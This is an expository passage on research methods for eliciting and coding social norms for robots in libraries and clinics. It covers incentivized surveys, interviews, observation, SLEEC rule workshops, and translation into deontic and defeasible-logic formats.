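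Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao's 2009 method has two steps. People first give their own view, without a bonus. Then the same people or a second group guess what the first answers were, and the researcher pays for correct guesses. Bicchieri and Xiao used a yes-or-no question and asked people to guess how many said yes, but the method also works with ratings.

Suppose that three groups of 20 visitors rate the whispered call, and the bonus is $2. The counts are invented.

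| Rating | Coordination task | Two-step: own view | Two-step: guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Very appropriate | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the coordination task, the ten visitors who chose "somewhat inappropriate" earn $2 each because it was the most common rating. A visitor who personally finds the call somewhat appropriate might see a 60% chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will be the most common rating and a 20% chance that her own view will be. She would earn $1.20 on average by choosing "somewhat inappropriate" and 40 cents by choosing "somewhat appropriate", so reporting her private opinion would cost her 80 cents on average.

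In the two-step method, the most common private view is "somewhat appropriate", but only five of the 20 people guess it and earn the bonus, while eleven guess "somewhat inappropriate". The researcher has found pluralistic ignorance, which the coordination task alone would not have revealed.

The coordination task removes the reward for a private or flattering answer, but it rewards any answer people can agree on. If all 20 visitors ticked the leftmost box, all 20 would earn $2 and the researcher would learn nothing about phone calls. In a library, a "No phones" sign in the photograph might have the same effect, even if visitors ignore the sign in practice.

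Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2022), in *The coordinating power of social norms*, examined this problem by attaching conspicuous smileys and other symbols to some of the ratings. Respondents mostly ignored the symbols where the norm was clear. Where it was unclear, the symbols distorted some ratings, although Charness and colleagues report that this did not recur in a second study. They also mention studies that found no distortion when the rival answer was a relevant law or information about what others do. A sign in the picture therefore seems to pose little danger, but it is easy to remove.

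The two-step method avoids the coordination problem because the people guessing have a fixed target. Its weak point is the unpaid first step. If visitors give flattering answers in that step and the second group expects them to, the second group will correctly guess those answers, not the actual norm. The method can also suggest a norm where none exists. If the researcher asks which of five empty chairs a visitor should take, people will name one even though any chair would do.

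### What the comparisons found

In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (2025), Huffman, Kohno and colleagues compared the methods using two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, one player has $10 and may give some of it to a stranger. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the first player may also take money from the other. Both versions can end in the same split, for example $8 and $2, but people judge taking more harshly than not giving. The researchers assigned each of 751 US adults to one version and one of five procedures. The table shows how much lower people rated splits that favored the first player when those splits involved taking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

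| Procedure | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Rate the action directly, unpaid | 0.43 |
| Guess the direct ratings, paid | 0.36 |
| Guess the direct ratings, unpaid | 0.27 |
| Coordination task, paid | 0.22 |
| Coordination task, unpaid | 0.17 |

Every procedure detected the difference, and payment had no statistically reliable effect. But the gap was about twice as large in the direct ratings as in the paid coordination task. Huffman and colleagues suspect that people attend less to the context when they are unsure how others will answer. Confusion may contribute, since nearly half of the people in the coordination task failed a question about their instructions on the first attempt, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who rated directly.

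A researcher using the coordination task might therefore miss a small difference between how people judge phone calls in a library and in a café. But nobody knows the true size of the gap, so the largest estimate isn't necessarily the best. Huffman and colleagues also used each set of ratings to predict how 106 students had played the games in the 2013 experiment. The direct ratings predicted best, but they beat the paid coordination task by less than two points on the measure of fit (AIC), a difference analysts usually consider negligible. In another comparison that Charness and colleagues describe, the coordination task predicted behavior better than the two-step method.

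The instructions for the direct ratings defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is correct or ethical, so the ratings were not purely private opinions. The procedure's success therefore supports asking a simple question about a shared standard, not asking people what they personally think.

Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, tested whether people give flattering answers in the unpaid first step of the two-step method. They used a variant of the dictator game and varied the threat of punishment by third-party monitors, which gave some respondents a reason to misstate their beliefs. The effect was fairly small and not statistically significant. Exploratory results suggest that the bias depends on whether people are aware of the incentive to misreport. Nurses whose manager might read their answers would be well aware of that incentive, so the small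 effect is only weak evidence that a clinic's survey would avoid the bias.

The best evidence for payment comes from *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026). In one of its three studies, people in the UK copied out strings of characters and learned that they had done better or worse than somebody else. They then rated how appropriate most others would find it to give a bonus to the better performer, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among the 1,504 people who were not paid for matching, those who stood to gain gave an average rating of 0.71, and those who stood to lose gave 0.63. Payment removed this small bias, with both groups averaging 0.67 among the 1,008 people who were paid.

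Reitmann, Mahé and colleagues (2026) found that payment mattered more when they asked whether it is appropriate for women to work. Men and women distinguished their own beliefs from those of others only when they had a financial incentive. One possible reason payment matters less in the dictator game is that most players privately agree with its norms, so their own beliefs differ little from those of others.

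### From money games to kitchens and clinics

Charness and colleagues note that the vast majority of checks on the coordination task use the dictator game, which seems to have strong, well-established norms. The comparison by Huffman and colleagues and the test of flattering answers both rely on the dictator game. The findings on tipping, punctuality and women's work concern everyday life, as do the stories about a beggar, a drug price and a lost wallet that Fallucchi and colleagues also used.

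The game involves two strangers and one decision, with no jobs or supervisors. In a restaurant kitchen, a cook asked to rate tasting sauce with a used spoon may know what the health code requires, what the chef says, and what the other cooks do when the chef is out. The cook may also taste sauce this way every night. The finding that payment makes no difference is the least likely to hold in a workplace like this, because it comes from a situation in which respondents had little to hide. The trouble with instructions probably does occur in other settings, and may be worse among tired or anxious patients than in an online panel.

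A sensible default for a kitchen or clinic is to ask what a named group would mind, without paying for correct answers. For behaviors in which respondents have a stake, the researcher can offer a randomly chosen half of them a bonus for guessing correctly. If the two halves' answers agree, she can drop the bonus next time. Questions about respondents' own conduct belong in a separate survey, because Görges and Nosenzo expect people to feel a stronger urge to justify themselves when one survey covers both norms and their own conduct.

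*The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of flattering answers in surveys, warns that common remedies can confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive. For example, a long promise of confidentiality before a question about whispering might make visitors wonder what the library is investigating.

### When there is more than one norm

All these questions assume that the group has one norm. Some visitors may believe that every call belongs outside, while others accept a whispered one, and each side may know about the other. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance*, developed the norm-drawing task for such cases. Respondents first draw up to ten norms that they think exist in the group, by marking each possible action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. They then divide 100 imaginary people among these norms. Their chance of winning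 a prize is the overlap between their division and the average one:

chance = sum over all norms of min(own share, average share).

Suppose a visitor assigns 70 people to "all calls outside" and 30 to "whispering is fine". On average, respondents assign 50 to the first, 40 to the second and 10 to "any call is fine", which she did not draw. Her chance is 50 + 30 + 0 = 80%. Her chance falls if she leaves out a norm that others drew or invents one that nobody else drew.

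Panizza and colleagues tried the task with 820 US residents, using the dictator game and a game in which one person divides money among three. People drew four to five norms on average, even for the dictator game. That number may be too high, because the interface had room for ten drawings, which could lead people to add more. Those who saw only one norm punished other players more often and more severely. The average ratings resembled those from the ordinary coordination task, so a researcher who needs only an average can use that simpler task.

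The drawings are useful to the library because they link judgments about different actions. Separate ratings might show that half the visitors accept whispered calls and half accept letting the phone ring, but not whether respondents think these are the same people. The task is too much work for 25 behaviors, but it suits a few related actions on which earlier ratings were split. A library that finds two norms may want to provide a separate room for each.

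### Yes-saying, scale use and careless answers

Some people agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Many seemed to do this in the recognition task, where they agreed with norms from other settings. To detect this, the researcher can include the statement "Regular visitors expect callers to go outside" and, several questions later, "Regular visitors don't mind calls at the tables". Anyone who agrees with both is probably agreeing by default. If many people do, she should ask respondents to choose between the two statements instead.

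People also use scales differently. One visitor may reserve "very inappropriate" for crimes, while another uses it for chewing gum. Researchers can detect this by including two behaviors with obvious ratings, such as reading silently and setting fire to a newspaper. If a visitor rates these "somewhat appropriate" and "somewhat inappropriate", she is avoiding the ends of the scale, and the order of her ratings is more informative than the numbers.

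For careless online answers, Fallucchi and colleagues used four checks in a study of 1,105 people:

- **A control question about the task.** Only 57% of unpaid and 60% of paid respondents knew that they were supposed to match other people's ratings. In the larger study with the copying task, payment raised the share from 61% to 72%.
- **A surprise question about a detail.** After a story about a student who walks off with a lost wallet, 46% of unpaid and 50% of paid respondents remembered the time on the coffee shop's clock.
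- **A reversed scale.** The last story had the ratings in the opposite order, so someone who rated taking the wallet "very appropriate" may have clicked by position.
- **The time taken.** The average was about five minutes, and a researcher can look for people who finished implausibly fast.

These checks detect different problems. People who fail the control question may have answered carefully but given their own opinion, so the researcher should explain the task again before they continue. Getting the clock question wrong is a poor reason to exclude anyone, because a person can judge a theft without noticing the time. For the library, the researcher could ask whether the caller whispered or spoke normally, because respondents need to know this to give a sensible rating.

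She should decide whom to exclude before she sees the results, and report the averages with and without the people who failed, as the researchers did for the 90-society survey. In a clinic, a patient may fail because of pain or limited English rather than indifference. A machine in the waiting room will have to serve these patients too, so she should offer them an interview instead of excluding them.

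## Interviews, observation and stakeholder workshops

A researcher may have several reasons to begin with something other than a survey. Some patients can't manage a questionnaire. A free list needs about twenty people who know the setting, and a small clinic may employ only five nurses. Patients can say that a nurse should be gentle, but not how she should check a dose. Where missing a norm could lead to injury, a designer can't rely on whatever respondents think of within a minute. A researcher who has never worked in a clinic also doesn't yet know which behaviors to ask about. For a robot that assists nurses, Malle and colleagues recommend consulting training materials and hospital manuals and interviewing the people concerned, in addition to using their own survey tasks.

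### Documents

Reading documents takes few resources and disturbs nobody, so the researcher can do it first. She copies every sentence in the clinic's manual that tells someone to do or not do something, and notes whom it applies to and when.

The more general the document, the more the researcher has to interpret. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) starts from guidance that people who use care services should be able to choose the support they receive. One action it derives from this is letting a user make her own tea if she has said she prefers to. The guidance doesn't mention tea, so the researcher should keep the original sentence next to any rule she derives this way.

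Manuals are most useful for emergencies, which observers rarely see and respondents rarely list, and least useful for rules that staff have quietly dropped. If the manual bans personal phones throughout the building but every nurse uses one in the break room, the researcher will learn about the exception only from the staff.

### Interviews

"What are the rules here?" invites official policy, especially from a manager. Questions about particular occasions leave less room for it. The researcher can ask a nurse for three things:

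1. "Take me through your last shift, from the moment you came in."
2. "Tell me about a time when somebody here was upset by what another person did."
3. "What did you last have to correct in a new colleague?"

The third question is useful because newcomers break rules that experienced staff no longer notice. Suppose the nurse recalls a trainee who called out a test result across the waiting room. The researcher then asks what the trainee should have done instead, whether calling out the result would have been all right in an empty room, and whether the nurse would have corrected a doctor for doing the same. The answers show what the rule requires, when it applies and to whom. The researcher should interview managers separately so that nurses don't have to contradict them in person.

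Interviews about robots often produce wishes along with norms. For *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), researchers observed and interviewed seven women, aged 29 to 64, who worked as caregivers in senior living communities. The caregivers looked at pictures of robots, one at a time, and described what each robot should do to help them. The researchers did not discourage unrealistic ideas about what robots can do, because they wanted to know what would be useful. This is sensible for choosing a robot's tasks, but a useful task is not necessarily a norm, because people may not object if the robot fails to do it.

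Other studies have produced similar mixtures. In *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), participants wanted healthcare robots to stay within clearly defined professional boundaries, and one proposed giving the robot a uniform. Focus groups for *Exploring the Use of Social Robots to Prepare Children for Radiological Procedures* (2025) wanted a guide robot tall enough to be seen in a crowded hospital, and one participant pointed out that the robot would always be dealing with both a parent and a child. The uniform and the height are design ideas. "Professional boundaries" could become a norm once someone explains what they cover, such as whether the robot may tell a patient her test results. The point about parent and child suggests a norm against talking only to the parent, but the interviewer would have to ask whether families would mind the robot doing that.

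Interviews can identify a norm and its exceptions, but their small samples give almost no information about how widely people share the norm. If five of seven caregivers mention a rule, the share of all caregivers who would mention it could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

### Observation

An observer should record what people do, the sanctions they use, such as a glare or a reprimand, and any repairs and apologies that follow. These are invented notes from a clinic's waiting room.

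| What happened | How others reacted | What the person did next |
|---|---|---|
| A man answered his phone | Two people looked up | Said "sorry" and went outside |
| A boy ran to the desk | His father called him back | Walked |
| A woman moved a stranger's coat off a chair | Nobody reacted | Sat down |

The apology is the best evidence in the table. The two people may have looked up out of curiosity, but the man's apology suggests he thought they had a right to object. The silence about the coat is harder to interpret. Perhaps moving the coat was acceptable, or perhaps its owner disliked making a scene, and the researcher can ask him afterwards.

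Observers can also count behaviors and compare the counts with appropriateness ratings. Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand (2015) did this in Estonia and Greece in *The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness*. They had 200 Estonians and 276 Greeks rate 15 behaviors in 15 situations on the six-point scale from the 33-nation survey. Psychology students also observed eight situations in Tallinn and Athens, with two students independently counting behaviors in each 20-minute session. Each situation had two sessions, except the Greek funeral, which had one.

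The counts were fairly reliable. The two observers' counts correlated at 0.97 on average in Estonia and 0.91 in Greece, and the counts from the two sessions correlated at 0.85 and 0.83. Six situations and 14 behaviors appeared in both parts of the study. The table shows how closely the average rating of each behavior matched how often the students saw it.

| Situation | Estonia | Greece |
|---|---|---|
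| Bank | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Funeral | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Restaurant | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| City sidewalk | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Public park | 0.38 | 0.47 |

All twelve correlations are positive, so people tend to behave in ways that others rate as appropriate. But each correlation is based on only 14 behaviors. A value of 0.54 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.8, so we can conclude little from the order of the situations.

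Ratings and behavior matched less well on the differences between the countries. Greeks gave lower average ratings than Estonians in 13 of the 15 situations, but observed behavior differed reliably in only two of eight, the funeral and the sidewalk, and the sidewalk was one of the two situations where average ratings did not differ. At the funerals, Greeks cried and blew their noses more, although they rated crying about the same as Estonians did and nose-blowing as considerably less appropriate. One unusually sad funeral may explain this. Whatever the reason, an observer who assumed that frequent behavior is accepted behavior would have concluded that Greeks are more tolerant of nose-blowing at funerals, when the ratings suggest the opposite.

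Frequency isn't obligation either. Realo and colleagues counted conduct but not reactions to it, so their observations can't separate norms from habits and desires.

Prohibitions are especially hard to observe because people mostly obey them. Suppose someone in the library is reprimanded for a phone call once every ten hours on average. Two 20-minute sessions would have about a 6% chance of catching a reprimand, and an observer would need 30 hours for a 95% chance. Garfinkel's students broke the rules themselves instead of waiting, but a researcher can't do that among patients.

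The observer also affects what she sees. Nurses who know that someone is taking notes may knock more carefully than usual, so it helps to stay for several days and give less weight to the first. In *Designing for Caregiving*, the researchers tried to watch without interfering, but one sometimes helped with the care, for example by holding materials. They took only field notes to protect the residents' privacy, so nobody can check the notes against a recording.

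### What observers learned from robots in hospitals

Ethnographic research, the close observation of people in their own surroundings, can show how norms differ between groups that share a building. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) used ethnographic data from a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. One unit welcomed the robot and another resented it, depending on their workload and how much it interrupted them, according to the summary in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026). The post-natal unit got on well with the robot. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* reports that staff there faced fewer critical situations and needed to multitask less, and that a maintenance worker was always available to load the linen.

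A survey of the whole hospital might have averaged the two units' responses into mild approval. The finding suggests building a norm set by treating each unit as a separate community and asking in each one when the robot may interrupt. The finding doesn't answer that question, because knowing that people resent a robot doesn't establish a rule about what it must do.

Staff may also be unsure which norms to apply to a robot. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* describes another study, by Ljungblad and colleagues, in which hospital staff treated a delivery robot at different times as an alien object, a machine, a worker and a work partner. A nurse might expect a work partner to wait its turn at the elevator, but a machine to let everyone else go first.

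*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) notes that people can mistake ethnographic work for unscientific, and mentions one study that observed a conversational robot in an elderly care center for three and a half months. A second observer, as in Estonia and Greece, partly answers this objection, but observers will probably agree less about whether a look was a reprimand than about whether somebody was eating.

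### Workshops

Interviews and observation show the researcher where people disagree, but don't make them respond to each other's reasons. In a workshop, staff, users and others affected propose rules, contest them and rank them. A workshop for the clinic's waiting room could run as follows.

1. Invite nurses, a receptionist, a cleaner, patients and a patient's relative, with enough patients that none of them has to speak for all.
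2. Describe an incident from the interviews, and have everyone write down a rule for it alone.
3. Read the rules aloud without names, and ask for cases in which each would be wrong.
4. Have everyone privately rate how serious it would be to break each rule.
5. Record the rules, the exceptions, the ratings by group and any remaining objections.

Having participants write down their views before discussing them and give their ratings in private keeps a confident doctor from settling every question. These steps do not help people who stay away because they are ill or cannot get time off, and a workshop can easily end up representing those whose employers pay them to attend.

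Participants may find it easier to begin with a drawing than with a rule. For *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), people in design workshops made and discussed storyboards of healthcare robots, including one that offers snacks and drinks in waiting areas. The group can look at what the robot does in the storyboard and ask when it must not do that. For example, a nurse would probably point out that some patients have to fast before a procedure.

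### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

The most developed workshop method produces SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions rather than its overall goals. Townsend and colleagues describe five stages, using a robot that helps people dress as their example. They would involve users, carers, health practitioners, lawyers, ethicists and developers, among others.

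In the first stage, participants choose the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy, privacy and preventing harm. In the second, they connect each principle to something the robot can do. For example, they interpret autonomy as following the user's instructions. Since the robot can understand speech and control the curtains, they write a preliminary rule that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

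In the third stage, they look for concerns, and somebody notices that the user may be undressed. Autonomy now conflicts with privacy. In the fourth stage, they decide that privacy matters more here and add an "unless" clause. In the fifth, they check the longer rule for new problems. A user whose robot refuses to obey may become highly distressed, so they add another clause. The rule now reads:

> When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
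> unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why,
> unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) specifies that if a rule has several such clauses and more than one condition holds, the outermost clause, here the last one, takes precedence.

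| | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Dressed** | Open | Open |
| **Undressed** | Keep closed and explain | Open |

The order of the clauses therefore matters. If the participants had put distress first and undress last, the robot would keep the curtains closed for a woman who is both undressed and highly distressed. They chose an order that puts preventing distress above privacy. Other participants might want the robot to offer her a robe first. Townsend and colleagues suggest another exception, for nights when the lights are off and nobody could see in.

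In terms of the working definition of a norm, "when" and "unless" give the context, "then" introduces a prescription, and "then not" introduces a prohibition. If an "unless" clause has no response, the rule doesn't apply in that case, so it neither requires nor forbids the action. The form doesn't include deontic force or prevalence, so the researcher has to record them separately.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) write rules as "when A then B unless C" instead of "if A and not C, then B" because lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists recommended this form, and because it is easier to read when a rule has several exceptions. They warn that the method can't guarantee that participants have found every exception.

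A rule for an assistive robot, described by Calinescu and colleagues, shows how serious a missing exception can be. The robot had to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a user on the floor, unless she did not assent. That exception respects a person who has slipped and doesn't want help. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never have called for her. A formal check of the rules revealed the problem, and the revised rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?"

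SLEEC workshops elicit views on what a robot ought to do, rather than what a community already demands. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues call on participants to imagine that they don't know their own place in society, a device from the philosopher John Rawls. This may produce fairer rules, but the answers then describe existing norms less closely. The method doesn't require consensus, and the 2022 paper treats unresolved disagreement as a result to record and plan for rather than a failure.

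### Cost and yield

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports on nine SLEEC projects, including care robots and a system for directing emergency patients. In each project, one or two technical participants worked with one to four non-technical ones. In total, they wrote 233 rules with 111 "unless" clauses. Developing, collecting and evaluating the projects took around 140 hours, or about 36 minutes per rule.

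All nine rule sets still had gaps after the participants reviewed them by hand. A computer check found 38 kinds of undesirable behavior that the rules failed to prevent, and 60% of all repairs added a rule. The participants were also co-authors of the paper and included a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and three engineers. The paper lists no patients or carers among them, so the rules are better evidence of what careful professionals think a robot should do than of what its users would demand.

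Papers disagree somewhat about how easily people without a technical background can write the rules themselves. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) calls the formal SLEEC language accessible to them, but finds the checking program's results hard for them to interpret. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), participants found writing in the language challenging and time-consuming, partly because the first version of the software did not catch mistakes such as undefined events. It seems safer to let participants state the rules in ordinary sentences, then have an engineer translate each rule and read it back to them with an example.

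Surveys collect more answers than interviews for the same money. In the robotics paper by Malle and colleagues, respondents spent little more than five hours in total on free lists for eight settings. The smart-home privacy survey collected ratings of thousands of information flows for $2,800. At the $40 an hour that caregivers received in *Designing for Caregiving*, the same sum would pay for 70 hours of interviews, not counting the interviewer's time.

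These figures don't measure the same thing. The free lists took extra hours to code and contain few exceptions, and respondents to the privacy survey could rate only flows that its designers had thought of. A survey is quick to run once the researcher knows what to ask, which she often learns from the slower methods.

### Workable sequences

For the library, a few interviews and a rating survey may be enough. The researcher interviews three librarians and five regular visitors about incidents and corrections, turns their answers into a list of 25 behaviors, and has 200 visitors rate them. The interviews supply items that she would have missed, and the ratings show which items reflect only one librarian's view.

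Studying a clinic takes more steps. The researcher reads the manual, observes for several days, and then interviews staff and patients about what she saw, since "Why did he apologize?" is easier to answer than a general question about rules. Workshop participants then draft rules with exceptions, and she tests the doubtful ones in a factorial survey of people who did not attend. The curtain rule would need only four vignettes, with the user dressed or undressed and calm or highly distressed. Adding whether the window faces a street or a garden would make eight. People who receive care and people who provide it should form separate groups of raters.

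Interviews can also follow a survey. If a survey shows that half the patients object strongly to a robot entering during an examination and half don't mind, the researcher can interview several people from each side. The two sides may have imagined different examinations, in which case the next survey should specify which one.

Some patients, such as a man with advanced dementia, cannot take part in any of this. The researcher can interview his relatives and caregivers and watch how he reacts during care. If he pulls up his blanket whenever the door opens, a robot should knock and wait before entering his room, whether or not the other residents would demand it.

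## Turning free-text answers into norm statements a machine can use

Free lists, interviews and workshops produce remarks in people's own words, such as "no food except water". Before a machine can use such a remark, someone has to code it by rewriting it as a norm statement that specifies whom the norm binds, the setting and conditions, the deontic operator and the action.

People rarely express norms as complete, structured statements. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) describes interviews with 76 people who made decisions about restoring oak woodlands around Chicago. The interviewees told anecdotes about how things get done, and the parts of a single norm could be scattered across an interview or several interviews. Watkins and Westphal first tried to mark norms passage by passage in a text-analysis program. When that failed, they reread the transcripts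 and entered each norm in a spreadsheet by hand, with one column for a plain English version and one for each component of the norm.

### Seven steps for six answers

Suppose an interviewer asks six visitors, "What should a newcomer know about how to behave in this library?" She writes down one answer from each, then asks each visitor what they meant.

| | Answer | What the visitor added |
|---|---|---|
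| 1 | "be quiet" | "Whispering is fine." |
| 2 | "don't talk" | "Not out loud, anyway." |
| 3 | "respect others" | "Don't spread your stuff over the whole table." |
| 4 | "no food except water" | "No coffee either." |
| 5 | "silence your phone and bring books back on time or you pay a fine" | "The fine is for the books." |
| 6 | "you can use the computers with a card, most people just watch videos" | Nothing |

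The researcher codes them in this order:

1. Split compound answers. Answer 5 becomes "silence your phone" and "bring books back on time or you pay a fine". Answer 6 becomes "you can use the computers with a card" and "most people just watch videos". Answer 4 stays whole because "except water" only limits the ban.
2. Merge paraphrases. Answers 1 and 2 get a single label, since both visitors accept whispering. The rest have no paraphrases here.
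3. Fix the action in words for something that others could see or hear. Answers 1 and 2 become "talk above a whisper", answer 3 "cover more than one place with belongings", and answer 4 "eat or drink". The phone, the books and the computers need only small changes.
4. Assign the deontic operator. Talking, covering the table, and eating or drinking are prohibitions. Silencing the phone and returning books are prescriptions, and using the computers is a permission.
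5. Record whom the norm binds and under what conditions. Only answer 6 names anyone in particular, people with a card.
6. Mark force and exceptions. Water is an exception to the ban in answer 4. Nobody used a word like "forbidden" or "frowned upon", so the force stays blank for now.
7. Set aside what is no norm. "Most people just watch videos" reports what people do, without any demand.

| Answer | Who | Operator | Action | Conditions | Exception or sanction |
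|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | [visitors] | must not | talk above a whisper | [at the reading tables] | |
| 3 | [visitors] | must not | cover more than one place with belongings | at a table | |
| 4 | [visitors] | must not | eat or drink | [inside the library] | except water |
| 5 | [visitors] | must | set their phones to silent | [inside the library] | |
| 5 | [borrowers] | must | return books by the due date | | or pay a fine |
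| 6 | cardholders | may | use the computers | | |

The square brackets mark what the researcher inferred. She takes this convention from *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020), a manual for coding policies. The manual also lets coders read a statement without conditions as applying "under all conditions". This default is risky for spoken answers, because a norm against shouting would then apply even to a visitor warning others of a fire. It is safer to leave the cell empty and treat the conditions as unknown.

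Frantz and Siddiki keep text that contains no norm as background, and the remark about videos is also worth keeping, as weak evidence of prevalence. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system with separate slots for how often something happens and whether it is permissible. "People never eat on the bus" goes in the first slot, and "You should not eat on the bus" goes in the second. In conversation, the two can be harder to tell apart. A visitor who says "people don't really eat in here" may be stating a rule politely, so the interviewer should ask whether anyone would mind.

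If nobody had asked the third visitor what she meant by "respect others", the coder should have classified it as a value and set it aside, because any action the coder supplied would have reflected the coder's own norm instead of hers.

### One norm or two, and how broad

The coders for Malle and colleagues merged "be quiet" with "don't talk" but kept "serve customers" apart from "deliver food", because the last two could refer to different norms. Merging the answers about noise makes sense for counting how many people think of it, but the two answers differ if taken literally. Someone who plays a video aloud without speaking breaks only "be quiet", and two people who whisper may break only "don't talk". A machine deciding whether to remind the whisperers needs to know which norm visitors mean.

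The test is to find an act that one answer forbids and the other allows, and ask visitors about it. Here the follow-up question was enough to decide. When it isn't, the researcher can give each answer a broad label ("noise") for counting and a narrow one ("talk above a whisper") for the norm set.

The same test helps decide how broad an action should be. "Make noise" is too broad because it includes coughing and typing, which few visitors would object to. "Eat sandwiches" is too narrow because it leaves the machine without a norm for eating pizza. A workable rule is to choose the broadest description that covers only actions nearly everyone would judge the same way. If visitors object to everything under "eat or drink" except water and cough drops, listing those two exceptions is simpler than listing all the forbidden foods.

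The two answers about noise also differ in form, since "be quiet" sounds like a prescription and "don't talk" like a prohibition. Without a convention, two coders who understood both answers could still assign different operators. The researcher might use whichever form names the more specific act, which here is the prohibition.

Coders can't rely on words like "must" to find the operator. The software in *MAIR* (2021), which extracted norms from documents about artificial intelligence, processed only sentences with modal verbs. It would have kept only one of the six library answers, the one with "can". Even "can" may mislead, because "you can return books at the desk" tells a newcomer where to return books and doesn't grant permission. In a free list, the word "eat" alone is a prohibition if the respondent wrote it under "What are you not allowed to do here?"

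### Why silence is not permission

None of the six visitors mentioned photographing strangers. Whether a machine may conclude that this is allowed depends on the kind of permission meant. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses a distinction from earlier work on deontic logic. An act is weakly permitted if a code of norms does not forbid it, and strongly permitted if the code explicitly allows it.

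Weak permission, which treats any act that isn't forbidden as permitted, is reasonable for a code meant to list every prohibition. But visitors who answer in a minute will leave out obvious prohibitions, such as the one against arson. The researcher should therefore record a permission only when respondents state one, and give acts with no stated norm a fourth value, "unknown", so that the machine asks or refrains.

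Weak permission can also result from an unresolved conflict between rules. In an example by Governatori and colleagues, one rule bars vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has stated which rule is stronger, their logic derives neither the ban nor the duty, so an ambulance is weakly permitted both to enter and to stay out. A designer who saw only this result might think the community had left the choice to the driver.

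### The same norm in three formats

The ban on eating and drinking has an exception, which makes it a good test of a format. In Malle's tuple it becomes:

- S: people who use and staff the town library
- C: a visitor, inside the library
- A: eat or drink
- D_f: −0.5
- P: unknown

The −0.5 is invented, since the answers contain no information about how strong the norm is. The exception needs a second tuple, with "drink water" as the action and 0 as the deontic value. Drinking water then falls under both tuples, and the notation can't mark which one takes precedence.

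The institutional grammar comes from political science. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, introduced it in 1995 to break down the rules, norms and shared strategies that guide people's behavior. It has five components, and the library norm fills them as follows:

- Attributes (who): visitors
- Deontic: must not
- Aim (the action): eat or drink anything except water
- Conditions: inside the library
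- Or else (the sanction): none stated

In this scheme a statement with all five components is a "rule", one without the "or else" is a "norm", and one that also lacks the deontic is a "strategy". Watkins and Westphal repeat Ostrom's example of a strategy, that the person who placed a phone call calls back if the line drops. Returning books on time is a rule because of the fine, and the ban on food is a norm. Malle's definition covers both because it does not depend on sanctions. Frantz and Siddiki treat the "or else" as a separate statement with its own actor. "Or pay a fine" then becomes "or else the library must charge the borrower a fine", which reveals a duty for the staff that the visitor never mentioned.

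A defeasible rule holds until an exception applies. In the notation of Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, [F] marks what is forbidden, [P] what is permitted and [O] what is obligatory. With "consume" for eating or drinking, the norm is:

r₁: visitor, inside ⇒ [F] consume

r₂: visitor, inside, water ⇒ [P] consume

r₂ > r₁

For a visitor with coffee, only r₁ applies, so the coffee is forbidden. For a visitor with water, both rules apply, and the last line gives priority to r₂. If water turns out to be forbidden next to the computers, the researcher adds a third rule that takes priority over r₂, without changing the existing rules. SLEEC rules express such exceptions in ordinary sentences, using "unless" clauses.

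An exception's operator matters as much as the main rule's. Governatori and colleagues show this with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, except where a sign permits them. If the coder writes the exception as an obligation and gives it priority over the ban, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. The same mistake in a library robot's rules would turn visitors' permission to drink water into an obligation.

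The institutional grammar is the most convenient of the three for coding by hand because its components match the columns of a spreadsheet. It covers spoken and observed norms as well as written ones, and software such as *IG Parser* (2025) supports it. A machine that has to reach a verdict needs the priorities of the defeasible rules, and one that weighs norms against each other needs the numbers in the tuple. The researcher can produce all three from one table with a column for each component.

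### Asking people for the conditions

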